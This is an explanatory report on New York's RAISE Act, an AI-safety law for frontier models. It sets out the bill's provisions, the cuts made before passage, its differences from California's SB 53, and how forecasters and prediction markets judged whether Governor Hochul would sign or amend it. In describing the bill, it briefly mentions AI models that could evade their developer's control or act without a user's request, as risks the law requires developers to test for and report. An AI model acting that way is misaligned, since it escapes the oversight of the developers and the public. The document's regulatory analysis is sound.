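# New York's RAISE Act: what was forecast, what was signed, and how close it came to California's SB 53

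## What was the RAISE Act, and how does a bill become law in New York?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Two Democrats sponsored it, Alex Bores in the State Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the State Senate. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. On 27 March 2026, she signed a second law that replaced its text. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

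For the six months between passage and signature, outsiders could only guess what New York would end up with. Some expected a stricter law than SB 53, which California adopted that September, and others expected a veto. Understanding their guesses requires knowing what was in the bill the legislature passed in June (the "June bill") and how an unusual practice in New York works. A governor there can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon rewrite it.

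### The June bill

Bores has a master's degree in machine learning and worked at the data company Palantir and at several startups. He told the AI news site Transformer, in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* (2025), that he wrote the bill because AI companies had not lived up to the spirit of safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He told Andrews, in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, that the bill held companies "to even less than what they promised". Many large developers already had safety plans, but Gounardes pointed out in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025) that no law required them to.

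Very few companies fell under the bill. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and more than $100 million of compute to train. Only the final training run counted towards the cost, at published US cloud prices. Failed runs and experiments didn't count, and a company with its own chips had to calculate the cost as if it had rented them.

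The definition also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one, or on the larger one's output, so that the smaller model gains similar abilities. A model distilled from a full-size frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. Companies use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own flagship models. The policy-tracking firm MultiState gave OpenAI's o3-mini as an example in *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), and noted that OpenAI had accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling ChatGPT.

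The duties fell on "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. Anyone who had built a full-size frontier model already met the spending condition, since one such model cost that much. But a startup that had spent only $6 million, distilling someone else's model, would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. Universities were exempt for academic research.

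MultiState expected the bill to cover OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and few other companies. Transformer added Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, which had no revenue but was probably doing large training runs. Most of these companies are in California, but the bill applied to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. MultiState thought this would have made it a national standard in practice.

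The bill's central concept was "critical harm", which it defined as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's model. The harm had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it.

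Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol. Deployment included the company's own use of the model, except for development and testing. The protocol had to describe reasonable protections against critical harm and the model's cybersecurity. It also had to explain in detail how the company tested for danger, including whether the model could evade its developer's control or help build another frontier model. The company had to publish the protocol with redactions, send a copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, and review it every year. It also had to keep records of its safety tests for as long as the model was in use and five years after, with enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

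Two further duties drew most of the attention. One required a developer to tell the state about a "safety incident" within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. Incidents could include theft of the model's weights, a failure of critical controls, unauthorized use, or a model acting without a user's request. Unless critical harm had actually occurred, such an event counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence that the risk of critical harm had increased, so a developer probably didn't have to report a stolen password that had no further consequence.

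The other was a ban on large developers deploying any frontier model if doing so would bring an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The text is broader than the descriptions in MultiState and Transformer, which both called it a ban on releasing a model that the company itself had found too dangerous. It does not mention the company's own finding, so the attorney general could in principle have argued that a release was unreasonable even if the developer's tests had found no problem. It is hard to say how far the attorney general could have taken this. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable".

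Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and private citizens had no right to sue under it. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Industry groups objected to the bill's premise as much as to its penalties. In a letter Andrews quoted, the AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, argued that no developer can foresee every harmful use of its product, that the bill would hold back open-source work, and that companies would keep advanced models out of New York. The first argument is somewhat persuasive against a ban based on risk, but less so against the duty to publish a protocol, since several of the companies in question were already publishing one.

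### What the sponsors had already given up

Bores told Transformer that he gave the leading AI companies an early draft around the autumn of 2024 and a second in December. Some sent detailed comments. Others, including venture capital groups in California, sent none and later paid for campaigns against the bill. He introduced the Assembly version on 5 March 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY A06453*, and Gounardes introduced the Senate version on 27 March. The text the New York State Senate printed that day was much tougher than the one that passed.

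| | First Senate print, 27 March 2025 | June bill |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Yearly, by a third party, with a published report | None |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation; up to $10,000 per employee, payable to that employee | No provision |
| Affiliated companies | Jointly liable if the group had arranged its structure to escape liability | No provision |
| Start of duties | Before a company trained the model that would make it a large developer | Before deployment |
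| Distilled models | All counted as frontier models | Only those above $5 million of compute |
| Harm by a third person | Developer answerable if it made the harm substantially easier or likelier | Only if the developer was a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and preventable |
| Maximum penalty | 5% of the cost of all frontier training compute, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million |

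The change in penalties helped the companies that spend the most on training. The two formulas give the same maximum penalty for a company that has spent $200 million, but for one that has spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million.

Most of the cuts came shortly before the vote. A second version, which the New York State Senate printed on 3 June, already had the fixed penalties but still contained the audits, the whistleblower section and the liability of affiliates. The third version, of 9 June, dropped all three, and both houses passed it three days later. City & State (2025), which covers New York politics, reported intense last-minute lobbying by technology companies in those weeks, so the cuts may have been made to get the bill passed. Bores gave a
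 milder explanation for dropping the whistleblower section, telling MultiState that New York's labor law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in it. The audits had raised doubts about their cost and effectiveness. In the week after the vote, an expert group on frontier AI policy in California published its final report, which recommended a similar kind of independent risk assessment.

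The bill that reached Hochul had therefore already been cut back from the sponsors' original proposal. It passed easily, with a Senate vote of 58 to 1, according to the copy of the official record in PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. Two Republican senators, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, co-sponsored it.

### The two California precedents

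Nearly everyone who made a forecast about New York used California as a guide. The earlier of the two California bills, SB 1047, would have put safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models. It prompted large lobbying campaigns and a short documentary. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 because he was concerned that it could stifle innovation. In *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), the law firm Morgan Lewis called SB 1047 the inspiration for the RAISE Act.

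Newsom signed the second, SB 53, in September 2025. It is a lighter law that relies mainly on transparency, requiring developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whereas the June bill used compute spending as its test. Transformer judged the June bill more ambitious, partly because of its ban on deployment.

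When New York's legislators voted, SB 53 was not yet law, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* said that New York might become the first state to regulate frontier AI. By the time Hochul had to decide, California's governor, a fellow Democrat who governs the industry's home state, had vetoed one AI safety bill, SB 1047, and signed another, SB 53. She therefore had a precedent for either choice, and could borrow from SB 53's finished text.

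### From passage to law

New York's constitution gives the governor a fixed time to act once a bill reaches her, but sets no deadline for the legislature to send her a bill after both houses pass it. Under legislative rules, MultiState explained, a bill that passes the Assembly first must go to the governor within 10, 30 or 45 days, depending on the season. If the Senate passes a bill first, as it did with the June bill, the sponsor can ask to have it held.

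By long custom, the legislature holds bills until the governor's office asks for them. Lawmakers could force the timing, but their leaders have typically agreed to wait, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025), and the governor's staff tends to ask late for bills that are controversial or legally complex. In 2023, for example, the legislature passed a ban on non-compete clauses in June, and Hochul called for it and vetoed it on 22 December. The RAISE Act waited 180 days, from its passage on 12 June 2025 to its delivery to Hochul on 9 December.

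The New York State Senate's copy of the constitution gives the governor ten days after delivery to act on a bill, excluding Sundays. Legal holidays do count, according to the glossary in the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process*. If the count starts the day after delivery and skips the one Sunday in between, Hochul had until Saturday 20 December. City & State (2025) described Friday the 19th as the deadline for nearly all the bills on her desk, and she signed the RAISE Act that day.

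Within those ten days the governor can sign the bill or veto it and return it with her objections. The legislature can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each house. An override was very unlikely in 2025 because the Democratic majority in the Senate no longer held two thirds of the seats, as the law firm Cozen O'Connor pointed out in its *New York Note* (2025).

A governor can also do nothing. For most of the year, a bill then becomes law without her signature once the ten days are up. But if a bill is still waiting when the year turns, the governor has 30 days, and the bill dies if she hasn't signed it by the end of them, which is called a pocket veto (City & State, 2024). The constitution ties the 30 days to the legislature's "final adjournment", and lawyers disagree about when that happens. *The Bill Passed*, by the state government watchdog group Reinvent Albany, found many bills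 that governors had received between 22 and 31 December and let die, and no record that the legislature had ever challenged this in court. Under another theory, the period starts earlier, as soon as fewer than ten countable days remain in the year, which in 2025 would have covered bills delivered on 20 December or later. On either view, the June bill arrived too early for a pocket veto, so Hochul would probably have had to veto it openly to stop it.

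There is one more option, and it decided what became of the RAISE Act. Hochul could agree to sign if the legislature promised to change the bill afterwards. Albany calls the promised change a chapter amendment, because a bill that becomes law gets a chapter number in that year's statutes. In outline it works like this:

1. While the legislature holds the bill, or during the ten days, the governor's staff negotiate changes with the sponsors and the legislative leaders.
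2. Once they agree, the governor signs the bill exactly as the two houses passed it. She cannot edit it.
3. The leaders introduce a separate bill that contains the agreed changes, usually early in the next session.
4. Both houses pass it, the governor signs it, and it amends or replaces the first law.

A chapter amendment is necessary because a bill's wording is fixed once both houses have passed it. In *King v. Cuomo*, New York's highest court held that the legislature must follow the constitution's steps for making a law and cannot add steps of its own. A chapter amendment therefore has to go through the whole process as a new statute, as willstrustsestates.info's *What is a chapter amendment in New York* explains.

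Chapter amendments can make tiny or drastic changes. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) remarks that they let Hochul approve a bill while altering even its basic intent. *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024) says that the practice puts major bills through two secret negotiations, one before the vote and one after it, and that Hochul uses it more than any governor before her. The RAISE Act text she signed on 19 December was the June bill, word for word, although the two sides had already agreed to replace it.

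In theory, this arrangement is risky for the governor, because she cannot withdraw her signature and no law or rule obliges the legislature to pass the amendment. If lawmakers had done nothing, the June bill would have taken effect ninety days after it became law. According to MultiState, however, no legislature has broken such a deal.

The legislature most likely keeps its promise to pass agreed amendments because it has to bargain with the governor again the next year. Lawmakers passed 856 bills in the 2025 session, and each needed the governor's signature or at least her inaction. Chapter amendments often save a bill she would otherwise veto. If the legislature got her signature and then kept the original text, it would get its way on that bill, but she would have little reason to sign another on a promise of later changes. She could veto the next doubtful bill outright, and the Senate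 majority did not have the votes to override her. The leaders who decide which bills reach the floor have the most to lose from that, since they are responsible for all the other bills too. An individual sponsor might have preferred to keep the June bill, but could not have blocked the amendment without those leaders.

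## Who expected New York to pass a stricter law than California's, and who expected a weaker one?

Hardly anyone predicted that New York would pass a stricter law than California's. Between June and early December 2025, the bill's opponents mostly warned of what would follow if Hochul signed the June bill unchanged, which did not mean they expected her to. The few people who predicted what she would do with the text expected something weaker than the June bill or closer to SB 53. None forecast a law weaker than SB 53.

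### Warnings from the bill's opponents

Trade groups opposed the bill before it passed. In R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (May 2025), the Chamber of Progress, the Business Software Alliance and several others argued that it put New York's leading position in technology at risk. They wanted rules against specific misuses of AI rather than rules for the underlying models. Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *RTFB*, his close reading of the bill from June, that none of those startups would have to do anything. He was probably right, since the bill's duties began at $100 million of spending on training compute.

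The claim that state laws would conflict came from NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies. On 17 June, five days after the vote, its policy director asked Hochul to veto the bill. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) warned that, if the bill were enacted, a "fractured and potentially contradictory web of state laws" would make compliance a nightmare and put companies based in New York at a disadvantage. He was also guessing about other states, because SB 53 was still only a bill.

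A closer match with California probably would not have satisfied NetChoice. Hedger also objected that the bill violated the First Amendment by making companies describe the harms their products might do, and SB 53 has much the same requirement.

In November, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto repeated the patchwork charge. They run Leading the Future, a super PAC with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They told CNBC that the bill was an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the AI race, according to the copy of CNBC's report in Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025). The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also backs, predicted on its campaign page, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, that the bill would crush small startups and drive businesses out of the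 state. Both groups were describing the effects of the June bill, and neither forecast what Hochul would sign.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in City Journal in July that California and New York both wanted to regulate frontier models beyond their own borders. On 18 September he told a House subcommittee that New York was considering over 130 AI measures and that Congress should override state rules on frontier models. His testimony, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (Thierer, 2025), argued that companies across the country would have to follow whichever large state was strictest. If so, the main danger is a single bad rule that everyone obeys, and differences between states matter less. Later in the year, *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* (Frazier and Thierer) warned of "confusing, contradictory state and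 local mandates" from New York, California and others. Thierer did not predict the RAISE Act's final wording in either the testimony or the later piece.

The clearest forecast that the June bill would survive intact came from OpenAI's o3-pro model. In June, Mowshowitz shared the model's estimate, which gave the bill a 65% chance of becoming law in its current form and a 15% chance of becoming law with chapter amendments. That works out to about an 81% chance that the text would stay the same if Hochul signed it. Mowshowitz gave no number of his own and expected a lot of industry lobbying.

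The model's 15% estimate is close to the rate at which Hochul amended bills in general, which MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* puts at roughly one in seven. But that average includes many routine bills that no one lobbies against. A bill that large companies were paying to defeat was surely more likely to be changed than most, so the estimate looks poor even without hindsight.

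### How far apart the two texts were

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. In October, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data and technology policy, compared the two texts in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Gluck found that they diverged in "several key respects", but neither was stricter throughout.

| | June bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on deployment | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
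| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Senior staff responsible for compliance | Developer must name them | No such duty |
| Deaths or serious injuries in the harm threshold | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Public report with each new frontier model | None | Required of every frontier developer |
| Whistleblowers | No provision | Protection for staff who work on safety risks |
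| Risks from the company's own use of its models | No separate report | Summary to the state every three months |
| Incident reports from the public | No provision | State must set up a way to make them |

The penalties were much higher in the June bill. Gluck also thought California's law was more prescriptive about the contents of the safety framework, which gave companies less freedom but made it clearer what would satisfy the law.

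It was also unclear which text covered more companies. Gluck thought SB 53 might, because some of its duties apply to all frontier developers, whatever their revenue. Transformer's example of Safe Superintelligence suggests that RAISE might, since a company without revenue would escape most of SB 53. Both can be right, because they were considering different companies.

Gluck was comparing texts and made no forecast, but her comparison helps in judging Hedger's warning. "Contradictory" was probably the wrong word, because two laws contradict each other only if obeying one means breaking the other, and none of the differences in the table seems to do that. A company that reported an incident within 72 hours would easily meet California's 15-day deadline, and one that held back a dangerous model would break no California rule. "Patchwork" was a fair word, because companies would have had to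 spend money writing two sets of documents and keeping track of two definitions of a reportable incident.

### Was California's law a floor or a ceiling?

In public, the sponsors played down the differences. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, described their bill as "like California's new law" and said the two states could create a "de facto national standard". They hoped for this outcome and were also trying to persuade Hochul to support the bill.

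When Bores talked about a floor that autumn, he meant a minimum standard for companies. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he described a company that spends six months on safety testing and loses customers to a rival that spends three. The first company then cuts its own testing to three months, then two, then one. He argued that a legal minimum would stop this because no company could gain by going below it. As a precedent, he cited New York's cybersecurity law. The state set rules for financial firms in 2017 and for anyone holding New Yorkers' data in 2019, and Wall Street did not move to Delaware. His argument supports an enforceable New York law, but not necessarily one stricter than SB 53.

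In December, Hochul proposed replacing the June bill with California's language. Sources told Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, that the RAISE Act was supposed to build on the California law. An anonymous source who had seen Hochul's draft said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" for AI regulation and would now "suddenly become the ceiling".

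"Always" is hard to reconcile with the dates. New York's legislature passed the June bill more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so lawmakers could not have known what law they would be building on. The June bill was also weaker than SB 53 on several points, including whistleblower protections.

The argument against merely copying SB 53 is stronger than the argument from history. When a state copies another state's privacy law, its residents gain new rights. SB 53, as Lapowsky explained, instead puts duties on developers, and the large ones already have to meet them in California. A New York copy would mainly let New York's attorney general punish violations too. One source saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it.

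In its newsletter of 7 October, MultiState (2025) also gave a reason to want the two laws to match, arguing that aligned laws in two large states would be easier to defend against the charge that state rules create a patchwork. Opponents were using that charge to argue that federal law should override state rules. Bores accepted part of it. In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025), he said that a federal law was the best solution to many of these problems, and that fifty states with fifty different rules forever would be "not good". He would count it as a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years. But he thought states could experiment in the meantime because they correct mistakes faster, and said that New York passed 774 laws in 2023 while Congress passed 27.

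Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, is harder to classify. Its president, Julie Samuels, told WRVO (2025) in June that the group did not oppose state regulation but would prefer a national standard. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as decisions in health care. Samuels (2025) wrote in *Tech:NYC's Statement After the Conclusion of the 2025 New York Legislative Session* that the bill "misses the mark". She did not ask New York to copy California's law in either statement.

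Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that AI companies and startups had been suggesting that the RAISE Act follow SB 53 more closely. Lapowsky's sources, however, said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the June bill's language to California's. Tech:NYC (2025) clearly praised alignment with California only on the day of the signing, when it reacted to the outcome by calling alignment "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

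Hochul and the law's sponsors still described it differently that day. Hochul said it created "a unified benchmark" with California (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). The sponsors' press release called it "a new floor for AI safety" (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025).

### Who expected a weaker text

The best early forecast came from people close to the negotiations, who told Transformer in early October that a veto was unlikely but that they feared industry pressure would weaken the bill. According to Transformer, the parts at risk were the ban on deployment and the requirements for reasonable protections and detailed descriptions in the safety protocol. These were among the ways the June bill went beyond SB 53. The insiders gave no probabilities, and some may have wanted to raise the alarm, but they were talking about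 what Hochul was likely to do with the text.

MultiState cautiously forecast a similar outcome, writing on 7 October that New York and California "could potentially" end up with more closely aligned laws through chapter amendments. The insiders also expected the text to move towards SB 53, but they saw this as dilution, whereas MultiState saw a political advantage.

Bores did not expect the June text to stay unchanged either. In the Tech Brew interview, published on 18 November, he said he expected the formal process of "potential amendments" to begin soon. He sounded relaxed, but a sponsor has good reason to sound relaxed during a negotiation, so his tone is weak evidence of how large he thought the changes would be.

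As late as 9 December, the day the bill reached Hochul, one supporter who was urging New Yorkers to phone her office declined to put any probability on substantial amendment. This person had seen two figures for how often Hochul amends bills, one in seven and one in three, but neither separated small corrections from rewrites. It was also unclear what counted as "substantial". Declining to guess was reasonable for someone outside the talks, although the insiders' warning had already been public for two months.

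### What the prediction of conflict left out

The warnings of conflict were useful as forecasts only if Hochul signed the June bill unchanged, and it was already public knowledge that month that she might not. MultiState published its explanation of chapter amendments on 17 June, the date on Hedger's letter, and said they can amount to "significant dilutions" of what the legislature passed. The Center for AI Safety also listed negotiated amendments among Hochul's options in June.

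In a Bloomberg TV interview on 10 September, which Thierer quoted in his testimony, Hochul said it was hard when each state had its own set of rules. "I don't think that's a model for inspiring innovation," she said. The remark was consistent with either a veto or a rewrite. But when Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, she had a finished text she could copy if her concern was differences between states.

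It would be unfair to treat Hedger's letter as a failed prediction. Someone who asks for a veto has to argue against the bill the legislature passed, and admitting that the governor could fix it would weaken the request. If she rewrites the bill because of such a warning, the outcome it described won't happen. An outsider would be mistaken to read these letters as evidence of what New York was going to enact.

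"Patchwork" was also too vague a term to test. After the signing, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* judged that the June bill would have diverged from California's law "much more sharply" than the agreed text. The American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* thanked Hochul for her amendments but still complained of "a growing patchwork". The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) similarly criticized the thresholds and triggers that still differed. Phillips-Robins and Singer's *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws* (2026) described "overwhelming convergence" between the same two states.

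If a patchwork means any additional state law that companies have to check, the warning would have come true whatever version Hochul signed, even an exact copy of SB 53. The text she signed mattered only for the narrower claim that New York's requirements would differ substantially from California's.

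## How likely did a veto seem?

For most of the second half of 2025, people who gave odds thought Hochul would probably sign the RAISE Act. Two small prediction markets gave it about a 60% chance of becoming law in the summer and autumn, and 80% in early December. About a week later, the odds had dropped below 50%. The main arguments for expecting a veto had been public since June, so they can't explain such a late drop.

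### Why a veto seemed possible

The closest precedent was Newsom's veto of SB 1047, and MultiState expected a similar "tsunami" of lobbying and press coverage over the RAISE Act. But Newsom had no equivalent of New York's chapter amendment, so a governor who likes a bill's aim but dislikes its text might well veto it in California but have it amended in New York.

Another precedent was Hochul's own veto of a ban on non-compete clauses, which stop employees from leaving for a rival firm. She vetoed the ban in December 2023, after a six-month wait. By late 2025 the RAISE Act seemed to be on the same course. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, counted 161 bills on her desk at midday on 9 December and only five that she had not yet asked for, including the RAISE Act.

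A long wait is weak evidence of a veto, however. According to Bragg and Mellins, Hochul's office asks for sensitive bills in December because the holidays are a quiet time for both vetoes and major amendments. She vetoed the non-compete ban, which had business opponents, but negotiated changes to two other bills that businesses also opposed. On the day of the veto, her office announced a compromise on a bill to restrict certain pesticides, with a waiver for farmers. A day later, she struck a deal on a bill to reveal who owns limited liability companies, after getting its public database removed.

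The industry began asking for a veto of the RAISE Act within a week of the vote. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2025), sent out its appeal on 17 June, the same date as NetChoice's letter. CCIA argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for uses they could not control, and that it would most affect openly shared models because their makers cannot monitor every user. Hedger made a similar point for NetChoice, comparing the bill to holding a carmaker liable when a driver speeds. Both overstated what the June bill did, because it limited a developer's responsibility for harm by other people and allowed only the attorney general to sue.

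These appeals don't help much with forecasting, since trade groups would have sent them whatever Hochul was planning. The campaign's spending is better evidence that signing would carry a political risk for her. Transformer reviewed state records showing that the American Innovators Network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025. The group had also spent over $100,000 since June on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads alone had appeared more than six million times, and some of its Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to the governor.

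Gounardes told Transformer that he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies tried to stop his children's online safety bill two years earlier. That bill became law, which is some reason to doubt that lobbying on this scale would lead to a veto.

The RAISE Act was also one of several bills the industry wanted Hochul to reject. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul urged to veto AI and social media bills* (2025) listed two others, one on health data and one requiring warnings on "addictive" online platforms. She vetoed the health-data bill on 19 December, the same day she signed the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Gov. Hochul Vetoes Bill With Health-Data Privacy Restrictions* (2025). She did so even though she had campaigned on abortion rights and the bill would have strengthened privacy for people seeking abortions, so she could presumably have vetoed an AI bill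 too.

### Why a signature seemed likelier

A veto became harder to justify once Newsom had signed SB 53, because Hochul could no longer say that no state had tried such a law, and the largest companies would have to publish safety frameworks in California whatever she did. That was partly why insiders in October thought a veto was unlikely, and Transformer's sources expected her to sign by early January.

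Bloomberg Government suggested in June that Hochul could avoid alienating business, civil rights groups or legislators by negotiating changes, known as chapter amendments, in exchange for her signature. Her later remarks were consistent with that. In August she spoke of "seeking a balance" on the bill. In September she complained about differing state rules, then said that "a lot of companies should be adopting these internal controls themselves", according to the LessWrong post.

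The bill's popularity probably mattered less. A June poll found that 84% of New Yorkers supported it, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who also supported the bill, admitted that few of them thought about it much. The near-unanimous Senate vote was not much protection either. Hochul vetoed 60-odd bills in 2025 that had passed without a vote against, according to New York Focus' *Here’s Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025).

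### How often does Hochul veto or amend a bill?

A forecaster without inside knowledge could start from Hochul's average veto rate. In 2021, the year she took office, she vetoed fewer than 60 of almost 900 bills, the lowest rate in at least a quarter of a century. In the next three years she vetoed about one in seven, according to New York Focus' *Here’s Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2024* (2025). In 2025 she vetoed 140 of 856 bills, or 16%.

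That average includes many bills unlike the RAISE Act. Hochul attributed about half of her 2025 vetoes to spending that the state budget had not planned for. She could hardly have given that reason for vetoing the RAISE Act, which put nearly all of its costs on a few companies. But the act also faced a paid campaign against it, which most bills don't. It is hard to say which difference matters more, but a veto was probably somewhat more likely than average.

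The rate of chapter amendments is more disputed. Bragg and Mellins reported in January 2024 that it was one in seven, twice the rate of Hochul's predecessor, Andrew Cuomo. In December 2025, Bores put it at one in three, according to the LessWrong post.

Bores's figure of one in three looks too high as a rate for all bills. New York Focus's other counts are much closer to one in seven. Hochul negotiated amendments to more than 150 bills in 2021, roughly one in six. In 2025 she vetoed or amended 228 bills, or 27%. Subtracting the vetoes leaves 88 amendments, about one in ten. Bores may have been thinking of major bills, or of bills that reach the governor late in the year, for which one in three is quite plausible.

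These counts mix small corrections with rewrites. That matters less for forecasting a veto than for forecasting the final text, because a veto depends on whether Hochul and the legislature reach any agreement at all.

### What the prediction markets showed

In a prediction market, people buy shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price is an estimate of the event's probability. Eric Neyman set up the larger of the two markets on the bill, Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*. Traders could bet that by that date the bill would have become law, passed without becoming law, or not passed. In the simpler market, Manifold's *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?*, they bet on whether Hochul would sign the bill by 31 December.

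Manifold uses a play currency called mana. The dates in the table are when copies of the market pages were saved, except for 8 December, when the LessWrong post reported both prices. The amounts are apparently the total traded up to each date.

| Date in 2025 | Market | Chance of becoming law | Mana traded so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August | Neyman's | 63% | 31,000 | Manifold |
| 16 August | Second | 59% | 199 | Manifold |
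| 13 October | Neyman's | 62% | 31,000 | Manifold |
| 30 October | Second | 60% | 349 | Manifold |
| 6 December | Neyman's | 70% | 51,000 | Manifold |
| 8 December | Both | 80% | Not reported | *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* |
| 15 December | Second | 49% | 11,000 | Manifold |
| 16 December | Neyman's | 43% | 66,000 | Manifold |

Mowshowitz had also quoted a Manifold price of 57% in June, soon after the bill passed. The o3-pro estimate he shared was more optimistic, at 80% with or without amendments. A search described in the LessWrong post found nothing on the bill at Kalshi, Polymarket or PredictIt, three larger prediction markets.

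These markets were tiny. By mid-December, Neyman's had apparently attracted only 32 traders and the second only 19. The total traded in Neyman's market was the same to the nearest thousand in August and October, so hardly anyone had traded during the ten weeks in which Newsom signed SB 53. The almost identical prices on those two dates therefore don't show that traders thought SB 53 made no difference to New York.

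A comment thread on the second market shows how easily one person could move the price. Neyman asked a trader who had pushed it down whether there was news. The trader knew of none and said he was lowering prices in inactive markets because the year was almost over. Lowering the price as time passes makes sense for an event that could happen on any day, since each day without it is some evidence that it won't happen, but it makes less sense for a bill that New York's governor was always likely to leave until December.

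Both markets also had end-of-year deadlines, while Transformer's sources thought Hochul might sign the bill in early January. In the autumn, traders saw a roughly 40% chance that the bill would miss the deadline, but some of that may have reflected a possible delay rather than a veto. Once the bill reached Hochul on 9 December, the ten-day limit applied, so delay could no longer explain a low price.

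### The drop in mid-December

Hochul's plan to copy SB 53 became public between 8 and 16 December, and Axios reported it on the 11th. City & State then described a stalemate in an article that Route Fifty, a news site for state and local government, also ran as *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*. Three people with knowledge of the talks said neither side seemed willing to move. Legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of SB 53, and a veto "appears likely" if Hochul's rewrite was her last offer. Her spokesperson did not directly address the possibility of a veto.

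This report is probably the main reason for the drop, but there was another in Neyman's market. Under his rules, from the start, a weakened bill would still count as the RAISE Act unless it became a fundamentally different one. On 11 December he ruled that a near-verbatim copy of SB 53 would be a different bill, so traders who bet on "has become law" could lose even if Hochul signed. Manifold's page also shows a sale of "has become law" shares for 9,710 mana next to his comment. The market had traded only 66,000 mana in total, so that sale could have moved the price by itself.

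The second market had no such rule. It covered only whether Hochul would sign, and it still fell from 80% to 49%, which suggests traders were mostly worried about a veto. The two markets aren't fully independent, since Neyman traded in both and others may have copied the price from one to the other.

Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site that combines its users' probability estimates without any betting, opened *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) on 28 November. It asked whether the bill would become law before 7 February 2026, a deadline that largely removed the problem of a January signature. An undated reading put the chance at 58.8%, up 27.7 points in a day. The previous day's figure, about 31%, is lower than any price in the table. Without a date, it is impossible to tell whether the jump came from news about the talks or from a few early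 forecasters changing their minds.

A price near 50% was reasonable given what outsiders knew in mid-December. Hochul clearly objected to the bill by then, so her veto rate for bills she objected to was a better starting point than her average over all bills. She vetoed 61% of the 228 bills she vetoed or amended in 2025. Excluding the half of her vetoes that she blamed on cost leaves about 70 vetoes and 88 amendments, a veto rate of 44%. Many of those amendments were probably small, uncontested corrections, so the rate for serious disagreements may have been higher. Forecasters did not yet have the full count, which New York Focus published on 23 December.

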